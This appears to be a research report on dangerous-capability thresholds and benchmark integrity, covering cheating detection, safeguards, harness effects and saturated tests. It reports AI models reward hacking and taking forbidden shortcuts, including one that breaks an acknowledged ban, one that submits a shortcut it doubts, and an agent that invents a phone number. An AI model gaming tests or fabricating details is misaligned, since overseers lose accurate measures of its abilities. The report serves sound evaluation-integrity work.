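Many audits don't report how sensitive their detectors are. AISI estimated how often its monitor misses known cases of cheating but doesn't give the rate in its post, and Dreadnode didn't measure the combined sensitivity of its four stages. Both audits found many shortcuts, so their detectors clearly work to some extent. But someone deciding whether a model's 12 clean passes put it over a threshold also needs to know how many shortcuts of each kind the detector would have missed.

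## Which safeguards keep a threshold accurate?

The most dependable safeguards block shortcuts before the test, so that evaluators don't have to detect them later. But blocking can make the test less realistic, because a tool that finds the answers is often one that a real user would give the model. Telling a model not to cheat takes almost no effort, but it works much better on some tasks than on others. Some shortcuts will get through anyway, so the people who write a threshold need to decide in advance how to count them.

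### Before the test

A model can't recall or look up test items as long as they stay private. The *Official Testing Policy* of ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, describes a public set, a "semi-private" set for testing leading commercial models, and a private set that only a few trusted parties can see. To test a company's model, ARC Prize has to send the semi-private puzzles to the company's servers. It makes companies agree not to keep the data, but acknowledges that puzzles may still leak, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. It also turns off web search, because a model could leak a puzzle by searching for it.

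ARC Prize watches for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private sets. If models do better on the public puzzles, which they may have seen in training, and the gap then narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked too. But the gap also shrinks when a model gets nearly everything right on both sets, with or without a leak. On ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, a leak would instead widen the gap, because the public puzzles are harder and ARC Prize expects lower scores on them.

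Outsiders can't easily check private test items for mistakes. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests a compromise: evaluators publish data on a representative subset of the tasks and hold back the rest.

Restricting internet access is the most direct defence against models looking up answers. According to NIST's *Background*, the testing company Scale AI caught models searching for the answers to benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered the models' performance by about 15%. That drop probably applies only to the questions whose answers the models had found, because Kouremetis and colleagues cite what appears to be the same study as finding that models located answers to about 3% of questions. Losing those answers could lower the score on a whole test by at most 3 points.

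In CAISI's old logs, models used the internet mostly to install software. On hacking exercises, they also read documentation and used FactorDB, a database of numbers and their factors that helps with some cryptography problems. CAISI is therefore taking its coding tests fully offline, while its hacking tests allow software installation and a list of approved sites.

An approved list can still hide ability that a real user would have. A model that could solve a cryptography exercise with a public database will fail if the database isn't on the list, but an attacker using the same model could open the site. AISI left the internet on in one evaluation to match what a capable human attacker could do. Internet access also creates risks, and AISI's security monitoring later flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from.

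Evaluators with the budget could run the test both with and without web access. The difference between the two scores would overstate the inflation from shortcuts, because models also use the web for legitimate research. Blocking only the pages that contain answers takes more work but interferes less with that research.

The grader needs protection too. CAISI recommends that evaluators stop models from editing the files used in scoring, and delete any leftover files or version histories that reveal the solution. It also recommends hidden checks, which can catch programs that merely store the answers to the visible tests.

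These fixes take engineering work, but they remove little that a legitimate solution needs. There is some evidence that they help. Kouremetis and colleagues cite Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark, in which hardening the test environment cut exploits by 87.7%, and Kang and colleagues, who used a design checklist to reduce CVE-Bench's overestimate of performance by 33%.

Written rules can forbid shortcuts that technical restrictions can't block, but evaluators can easily write the wrong rules. CAISI found that its Cybench prompt didn't forbid models from looking up flags or walkthroughs. Its CVE-Bench prompt was too strict because it forbade models from looking up anything beyond the supplied material, although CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target software's source code, as human researchers often do. A model that followed this rule had less information than one that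 broke it, so the score partly depended on whether the model followed the rule.

The new CVE-Bench rules let models inspect the source code but not look up exploits or detailed analyses of the flaw. A model also fails if it gets the required result without using the specified flaw. This closes a loophole that Hamin and Edelman describe in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, where models crashed the target server with generic denial-of-service attacks. Clearer rules also made CAISI's audits more accurate by reducing false alarms from its AI reviewers.

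### During the test

Dreadnode's experiment is the best evidence on whether a rule in the prompt changes what models do on a hacking test. The table shows how the results changed with the two bans on cheating.

| | No ban | Milder ban | Strictest ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a shortcut attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes with a shortcut | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Attempts involving the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
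| Attempts involving the test's own infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |
| Average clean solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

The milder ban's figures cover 21 models instead of 22 because one model ended most of its runs without doing anything. Some attempts involved both the web and the infrastructure, so they appear in two rows.

Both bans substantially reduced shortcut attempts, and neither lowered the average clean solve rate. Attempts on the test's infrastructure, such as searching the model's own machine for flag files, made up a larger share of the remaining attempts, mostly because web attempts fell by 84%. Infrastructure attempts rose only from 15 to 20 under the strictest ban, which could be chance, though seven models that hadn't tried this before began to. Evaluators can block many of these attempts by keeping flags and scoring files off the model's machine, so a ban and an isolated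 grader work well together.

The averages don't show that some models hardly responded to the prompts. Eight models still had shortcut passes under the strictest ban. One of them, Grok 4.20, made 10 of the 43 remaining shortcut attempts and passed four exercises, only one without a shortcut. A threshold applies to one model at a time, so an evaluator can't assume a prompt will work on the next model because it worked on most others.

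A model can also acknowledge the ban, follow it for a while and then break it. Under the strictest ban, Qwen 3.6 Plus spent about 145 messages on a cryptography exercise, searched for the exercise by name and found a write-up, which it noted it shouldn't read. About 80 messages later, still stuck, it opened the write-up and used the solution.

Bans seem to work less well when the shortcut is part of the material the model is supposed to use. *BAITBENCH* tested seven AI agents on machine-learning tasks containing patterns that raise a model's score on visible data but don't hold on hidden data. A rule warning the agents against leaked, duplicated or overlapping data reduced the share of runs that ended in reward hacking, where the submitted solution relied on such a pattern, only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

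Six of the models were also in Dreadnode's experiment. The table compares how they responded to the two kinds of instruction.

| Model | Dreadnode: no ban, then strictest ban | *BAITBENCH*: no rule, then rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5%, then 8.7% | 62.2%, then 37.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.4%, then 4.3% | 78.9%, then 73.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.4%, then 0% | 67.8%, then 62.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.7%, then 0% | 51.1%, then 59.4% |
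| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.4%, then 4.3% | 73.9%, then 65.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.0%, then 13.0% | 66.1%, then 58.3% |

The rates aren't comparable, because Dreadnode counted attempts and *BAITBENCH* judged finished solutions. But the same models responded very differently in the two studies, which suggests the task matters as well as the model. Dreadnode's ban named actions a model can easily recognise, such as searching for a write-up. In *BAITBENCH*, a model has to judge whether a pattern in its data is a real signal or a leak. That may explain the difference, though nobody has tested it.

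Asking the agents to reflect didn't help either. In another version of the experiment, each agent had to label every result as valid or not when recording it and briefly explain why. Reward hacking occurred in 35 of 63 runs (55.6%) without this step and 40 of 71 (56.3%) with it. In an earlier trial on a different task, the agent cheated in two of three runs without a required log and in none of three with one, but with so few runs, that difference could easily have been luck.

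In about a third of its reward-hacking runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned whether its shortcut was valid but still submitted the solution, so ignorance doesn't seem to be the main problem. Hidden data are a better safeguard because they don't depend on the model's cooperation. On the task scored by accuracy, solutions that the judges labelled as reward hacking scored a median of 25 percentage points lower on the hidden data than on the visible data, compared with half a point for the other solutions. The judges had seen both scores, so this doesn't independently confirm their labels, but an evaluator who scores only the hidden data doesn't need the labels.

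### After the test

Once evaluators have audited the transcripts, they can publish both the pass rate and the clean solve rate with almost no extra work. Kouremetis and colleagues recommend this for any test on which models can cheat. Readers can then see whether the threshold falls between the two rates. If it does, the audit alone can't establish whether the model has reached the threshold.

Rerunning the affected items with the loophole closed can show whether a model can solve them without the shortcut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that an improved audit of BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, found 11 items that a group of agents working together had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those items, and the agents still got 8 of the 11 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

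Anthropic used a different counting rule for the single-agent version of the same test. The new audit found three unintended solutions, and Anthropic marked them wrong without a rerun, which also lowered the score by 0.24 points. If it had done the same with the 11 items from the other version, that version's score would have fallen by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24, overstating the inflation almost fourfold. Eleven items are too few to show how often marking shortcuts wrong overstates inflation, but even one developer can use two counting rules on one benchmark.

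A rerun should include failed attempts too, because rerunning only the passes can only correct the score downwards. In Dreadnode's baseline, models tried a shortcut and still failed in 89 runs. In some of those runs, they may have wasted time that they could have used to solve the exercise.

CAISI suggests two ways to handle runs in which a model breaks the rules. Evaluators can find and discard these runs if there are few, or have an AI judge automatically mark them as failures if there are many. This is practical for research, but evaluators learn how common rule-breaking is only after the test. If a safety duty depends on the score, a company could then choose the method that keeps its model under the threshold.

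An outside evaluator has less reason to make that choice in the company's favour. Publishing transcripts also lets others check it. The SWE-bench project hosts the logs behind its leaderboard scores. After people discovered that models could find fixes in the software's version history, outsiders used those logs to assess how much this had affected the rankings.

ARC Prize has rules to protect its independence, which matter because AI companies are among its donors. Staff and board members with an interest in a company take no part in decisions about that company's results, and donors can't delay publication. But if a model isn't yet public, ARC Prize can publish its results up to 30 days after release. That is fine for a leaderboard but too late for a threshold that determines whether a company may release the model.

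AISI warns that faster release schedules could pressure outside evaluators to skip the verification that a reliable result requires. A company that wants an outside check before release therefore has to schedule time for it.

### The same model at 62.7% and 99.9%

A harness can change a score more than most shortcuts do, even when the model does nothing wrong. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on small games whose rules they have to work out, and scores them on how many actions they need compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model's best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other, according to ARC Prize's report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

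The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it keep notes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness also uses features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table shows some of the scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
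|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test a dangerous capability, but suppose a safety rule took effect at a score of 50%. Astra would trigger it at every setting listed for the Provider Adapter, but at only two of the five for the Standard harness. Astra also scored higher in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with a little. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so this difference could be due to chance.

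OpenAI had complained about the harness two months earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once a conversation became too long. With the settings OpenAI uses in its own products, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI gains from higher scores, but its argument is sound for a safety test. If ordinary users get the better settings, a test without those settings understates what they can do with the model.

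The Standard harness is still the better choice for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness. A safety rule that compares a new model with a reference model could have the same problem if the two are tested with different harnesses.

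For a fixed threshold on a dangerous capability, testing with both harnesses and acting on the higher score is more cautious. Even the higher score may understate what the model can do if somebody later builds a better harness. According to TNW, Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, completed every level of ARC-AGI-3 in a harness made by Nvidia. A company should therefore be free to improve its harness, but it should choose which one to use before it sees the score that will be compared with the threshold.

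Smaller details of how a test is run also matter. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and learned that other evaluators ran it without access only by reading their published transcripts. TNW also reports that OpenAI changed GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on another benchmark, ExploitBench, from 5.5% to 11.5%, enough to cross a 10% threshold, using a reasoning setting that it doesn't sell.

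Test runs can also exceed a policy's spending limit. ARC Prize's policy caps a run at $10,000, but its table lists every Astra run as costing between about $17,000 and $50,000. The scores might have been different if the cap had been strictly enforced.

The rule should also specify how many times each model attempts each exercise. In a company blog post, Kouremetis and colleagues wrote that anti-cheating prompts had "backfired" on four models, which cheated more when told not to. In the full paper, they say that chance could explain such increases, since each model tried each exercise only once per prompt. Based on their estimate of how often results change between runs, chance alone can move a model's total on 23 exercises up or down by about 3, or 13 percentage points. Averaging five runs would reduce this to about 6 points, at five times the cost.

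### A 50% threshold written out in full

Suppose a company's framework contains this rule: "If a model scores above 50% on the hacking benchmark, we will carry out full dangerous-capability tests." The version below adds what this rule is missing. The benchmark and all the figures are invented.

1. The company uses version 2.1 of the benchmark and all 400 of its items, which nobody has published.
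2. It tests the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, at the highest reasoning setting. It uses both the benchmark's standard harness and the best harness that the company has, and names both before the test. If they lead to different decisions, the stricter decision applies.
3. In both harnesses, the model has a command line, two hours per item, permission to install software and access to a published list of reference sites. The prompt states every rule that the evaluators will enforce.
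4. The model tries each item once in each harness. Nobody repeats the test except under rule 6.
5. An outside evaluator audits the transcripts. If the model tried a shortcut on an item, successfully or not, the item counts as a failure in the lower score and as a success in the upper score.
6. The company may close the shortcuts and rerun all the affected items once. The new results replace the old ones, and rule 5 applies to any new shortcuts.
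7. The lower bound is the bottom of the 95% interval around the lower score. The upper bound is the top of the 95% interval around the upper score.
8. If the upper bound is under 50%, the company doesn't have to do the closer tests. If the lower bound is at least 50%, it does. If the line falls between them, the company starts the closer tests within two weeks, and may stop them only if the rerun brings the upper bound under 50%.

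Suppose a model passes 228 of the 400 items (57%) and both harnesses give the same result. Under the original rule, it has crossed the threshold. The audit finds that 60 of those passes involved a shortcut and that the model also tried a shortcut on 20 items it failed. Counting the 60 as failures gives a lower score of 168 (42%), and counting the 20 as passes gives an upper score of 248 (62%). With the Wilson interval, the range widens to 37–67%, which includes the threshold.

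The company now closes the shortcuts and reruns the 80 affected items. The table shows two possible results and what each would mean if the 50% threshold were used as a screening trigger or as a rule-out.

| Result | Bounds | Screening trigger | Rule-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rerun | 37% and 67% | Start closer tests | Capability not ruled out |
| The model solves 10 of the 80 | 40% and 49% | Closer tests can stop | Capability ruled out |
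| The model solves 56 of the 80 | 51% and 61% | Closer tests continue | Capability not ruled out |

Even before the rerun, a screening trigger clearly requires further testing. If the closer tests are cheap, the company could skip the audit and the rerun and run them on every model with a pass rate above 50%. It would sometimes test a harmless model, but it would save time.

For a rule-out, the same bounds are inconclusive. The company can't cite the result as evidence that the model is safe, though the result doesn't show that it is dangerous either. The company has to keep the precautions it would use for a model with the capability until a rerun or another test shows that this one lacks it. A rerun is much more useful here because it could let the company drop those precautions.

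The company also has more reason to distort a rule-out. If it blocked shortcuts by switching off the internet, the model might solve only 10 of the 80 items because it had lost its reference sites. The upper bound of 49% would then show only that the model was under the 50% line without those sites, which an attacker would have. For a rule-out, the company should block the pages that contain answers and leave the other permitted tools available. It should also set the line well below the score expected of a dangerous model, which would probably put it lower than 50%.

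Rule 6 allows only one rerun because a company that could keep testing would eventually get a low score. A model whose true score is exactly 50% has about a 2.5% chance of getting an upper bound under 50% in any one test, even if it takes no shortcuts. If the company could run ten independent tests and report the lowest result, that chance would rise to about 22%.

A rule-out clause also has to specify what the company does when a model no longer scores below the threshold. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could easily rule out a dangerous level of ability in AI research. Anthropic still ruled that level out, but based mainly on staff impressions and an employee survey. It also prepared a report on the model's sabotage risk, meant to meet the stricter level's standard, so that compliance wouldn't depend on that judgement.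 It had committed to such reports in the previous model's system card, before it had Opus 4.6's results.

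## Should thresholds stay numerical when benchmarks wear out?

A test can wear out after a company has written a careful rule around its scores. Its questions leak into training data, or models come to score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them, which evaluators call saturation. Some developers have responded by relying more on expert judgement, which doesn't wear out in the same way but is slower and harder for outsiders to check. Numbers are still the better way to decide when somebody must examine a model closely, but they are much less useful for settling what the examination has found.

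### Two coding tests in five months

SWE-bench Verified, the test behind Anthropic's 50% check on Claude Opus 4, has 500 items. In each, the model must repair code given a description of a real software fault, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI released this set in August 2024 after engineers removed bad items from an older version. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and advised other developers to stop too.

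At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 items and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't mentioned.

The 59.4% rate of serious faults applies only to the 138 items OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model o3 had failed to solve them consistently in 64 attempts. Faulty items are more common among those that models fail. About 82 items had serious faults, or 16.4% of the test's 500. If nobody could solve those honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. The other 362 items may also have faults. An audit of failures is unlikely to find tests that accept incorrect fixes, because those items show up as passes.

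OpenAI also found contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 items that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included information about a later version of the software. Those 31 items make up 6.2% of the test, which is about equal to the rise in the best score over the previous six months. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every item. Because GPT-5 had the answers, another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some items. That proves exposure, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points it added to any model's score.

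OpenAI recommended replacing it with a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* announced that the center's public dashboard would track the new test too, for a separate reason: leading models were nearing the top score on the old one. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public items are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken items (27.4%), and human engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Both groups checked only 286 items that an automatic filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults that the filter missed.

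Some of these faults lower scores and others raise them. The best model passed 80.3% of the items, but by the engineers' count only 65.9% were sound, so broken items that it passed made up at least 14.4% of the test. Weak tests that accept incomplete repairs were the most common complaint for 9.4% of items, so they probably don't explain all of this. The remaining 5 points or so would have come from items whose instructions or tests should have made an honest pass difficult. Lucky guesses or copying may account for some of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models took solutions from the software's stored history.

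### The day after an audit

Suppose a company's framework had required full dangerous-capability tests once a model passed 85% on SWE-bench Verified. If the 82 faulty items were impossible to solve honestly, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6% and never trigger the tests, but one that had also memorised answers to a few of the faulty items could. A rule that cleared models scoring below 50% would also be too lenient, because a model able to solve 55% of the sound items would score only 46%.

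The rule would remain in force after OpenAI's announcement, which couldn't change another company's framework, because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published. The developer could amend its framework to use Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommended in February, but would then have had to switch again in July. Each switch would also require a new threshold, because 50% on one test doesn't mean the same as 50% on the other.

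Nearly saturated tests make poor triggers even when their items are sound. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, about 7 points a month, while the best score on Verified rose about 1 point a month. At those rates, a 3-point error would change the date when models cross a threshold by about two weeks on Pro and three months on Verified.

### What replaced the numbers at Anthropic

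Anthropic's tests for automated AI research have worn out this way. In May 2025, the company could still check Claude Opus 4 against a benchmark threshold, but by February 2026 it was relying mainly on staff impressions and a survey to assess Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 also scored nearly perfectly on Cybench, which left almost no room for the test to measure further improvement in hacking. In its system card for a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations". *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) quotes this as a sign that developers need other methods.

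Anthropic's policy still includes a numerical threshold, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes as AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. No test can measure this doubling, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company revised its threshold for automated research during 2026.

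METR tried to measure how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress in an 11-week investigation, for which Anthropic supplied internal data and interviews. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused between half and all of the extra 0.9, it would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9 times the old one. Anthropic could have been clearly below a doubling or past it, depending on how one reads the threshold and the interval.

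Benchmarks are still part of this estimate. If shortcuts inflated every model's score by the same amount, the growth rate wouldn't change much, but if newer models take more shortcuts than older ones, progress will look faster than it is. The staff evidence has other problems. In informal polls and interviews, employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. People can work much faster without the company's models improving at the same rate, so the figures of 12 and 1.9 are compatible, but a company that had only the staff reports might draw a very different conclusion.

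People who knew the evidence well reached different verdicts:

| Date in 2026 | Who | Verdict on the research threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | METR, on models as of 15 July | Plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold |
| 9 November | Anthropic, on its new model Mythos 5.2 | Not met, though uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic, in a filing for investors | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

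The first verdict comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Zinner points out that the other two verdicts can both be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of Anthropic's research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

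Judgement did have an advantage here, because it let Anthropic act on a trend before any released model had crossed the threshold. Only a model that someone has tested can trigger a benchmark threshold. But outsiders can't tell how close the decision was. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster.

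### The case for a number, and a line at two months

If a framework sets a line at 50% and a model scores 57%, anyone can see that the company has a duty. The company chose the number before it knew the score, so it can't quietly decide afterwards that "significant" means something stronger. This matters most when a delay would be expensive. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while METR was investigating, but it still declared its threshold met. Commercial pressure therefore doesn't always stop a company from making such a declaration, although a company also has its own reasons to disclose risks to investors.

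A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues for replacing one of OpenAI's worded thresholds with a number. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, sustained for several months. The post argues that OpenAI hasn't defined a generation or "several months", and that the threshold would be triggered too late, since six months at five times the 2024 pace would amount to two and a half years of progress.

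The author also complains that self-improvement was the only category in GPT-5.5's system card with no outside evaluator. METR has since assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against this level, which partly answers that complaint.

The proposed replacement is to halt when an independent body judges that METR's 50% time horizon has passed two months. Two months is the author's estimate of how long a good researcher needs to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The author admits that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, but says they care more about having a concrete commitment.

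Even the two-month figure is ambiguous, because it could mean about 350 hours of full-time work or about 1,460 hours on the calendar. If models start from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 and double every 3.5 months, as the post assumes, they would reach 350 hours in about 17 months and 1,460 hours in about 24. The post's forecast of roughly two years therefore fits calendar hours, even though its comparison with a researcher's work fits full-time working hours.

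METR's original tasks can't measure either. Even 350 hours is more than 20 times the 16-hour limit above which METR considers its results unreliable. Below that limit, METR found that reasonable changes in the analysis already alter the results for recent models:

| Change | Effect on the 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake in the curve fitting, March 2026 | Up to 20% lower |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower |
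| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

In one of METR's checks, the analyst replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, and the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. A model near a halting threshold could therefore drop below it by getting better at easy tasks.

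Most of these problems may be tolerable in a rule meant to work years ahead. If horizons double every 3.5 months, an error of a factor of two changes the date of the halt by only 3.5 months. How evaluators count cheating matters far more, so the rule would also have to specify that. GPT-5.6 Sol's highest estimate was 24 times its lowest, a difference of about 16 months at the same rate.

This conversion from errors into months assumes that each doubling of task length is equally hard. Fithian (2026) tested the assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty was close to regular, but the data can't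 show whether it stays regular up to 350 hours.

METR's November update added much longer tasks, so the 16-hour limit may have changed. But Kinniment and colleagues write in their title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and task length is only part of the difficulty. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A model that could finish a two-month programming task might still be unable to write the research paper that the threshold was meant to represent.

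Figures from real work suggest a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That implies a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data of this kind to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. Naam may be right about the size of the gap, but the two sets of tasks differ in more than realism. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for running finished models, so the average depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

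A halt would also depend on METR measuring the right models in time. METR doesn't promise to test every important model, and by August it had published no time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes the figure only once the model is public. The proposal would therefore need a law or contract giving an evaluator access before release.

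### Studying a few real tasks closely

Microsoft favors qualitative thresholds because they are flexible. Kapoor and colleagues argue that scores are not enough because developers can train a model to do well on any task specified precisely enough to grade automatically, without the model gaining the wider ability. Scores can also understate a model's ability, for example when a model that could otherwise do the whole task gets stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots.

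One proposal is to add "open-world evaluations", in which evaluators give an AI agent one or a few long, realistic tasks, often on live services. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. The evaluators then study the record of the run in detail instead of calculating a score.

In the first trial, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier.

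The record showed two problems that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and the published app has a sound switch that does nothing. An evaluator worried about unsupervised agents would probably learn more from the invented number than from Apple's approval.

But this single run shows that the agent can publish an app and gives little evidence of how often it would succeed. By the Wilson interval, one success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate above about 21%. A single failure would be even harder to interpret, because an agent that succeeds half the time has an even chance of failing any one trial. These studies can therefore provide much stronger evidence that a capability exists than that it doesn't.

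They are also expensive and slow. The trial cost about $1,000, nearly all of it spent checking whether Apple had replied. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of another experiment, in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, at about $20,000. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic finished training two more internal models at around the same time.

Evaluators also have a lot of discretion. They decide whether an intervention was the agent's fault, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they made a judgement call when they blamed the crash on the software. Shortcuts remain a problem because, on the open internet, it is hard to tell whether an agent can do a kind of task or has only found a solution to this particular one. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the full record, which lets other people look for what the evaluators missed.

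### A number that starts a review

A framework can combine the two approaches by using a number to force a review and letting a named reviewer decide whether to halt. The number should be in a range where the test still works. With METR's original tasks, that would mean a review at 16 hours instead of a halt at 350. Leading models have probably reached 16 hours already, so companies would now have to arrange a review of each major new model.

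Companies could also use numbers from real work as triggers, such as how often agents succeed at research tasks at OpenAI. These numbers don't rely on a fixed set of test items that could leak, and OpenAI wants the law to require AI developers to report such indicators. But the company does the measuring, and its staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would keep the success rate down.

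The framework should name the reviewer, the deadline and the records the reviewer can see. If the reviewer can't reach a verdict in time, the company should keep the precautions it would use for a dangerous model. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a useful minimum for publication because it allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

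Such a reviewer would still need the power to act. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would have government agencies or licensed organisations test frontier models and let regulators block a release or even internal training (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Licensing would also make it harder for a company to pick a lenient reviewer.

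The last part is an expiry date for the test, perhaps six months after the company adopts it, unless the reviewer renews it. The reviewer should also be able to retire the test early, for example if an audit finds that more than 5% of items are broken. The company shouldn't make this decision, because it benefits from finding the test faulty when its model is about to cross a threshold. To remove that incentive altogether, the framework can require a review of every major new model until a replacement test is ready.

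The replacement benchmark needs a threshold roughly equivalent to the old one, which evaluators can find by running the same models on both tests. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 31% | 12% |
| B | 46% | 24% |
| C | 58% | 35% |
| D | 71% | 52% |

The old 50% threshold falls between models B and C, so the new one should fall between 24% and 35%, and a cautious company would choose 25%. This works only if the old scores were reasonably accurate. If C reached 58% partly from memory, a 25% threshold might trigger reviews earlier than the old rule intended. If faulty items lowered B's score to 46% when it could solve more than half, B should already have had a review, and a 25% threshold would miss the next model like it.
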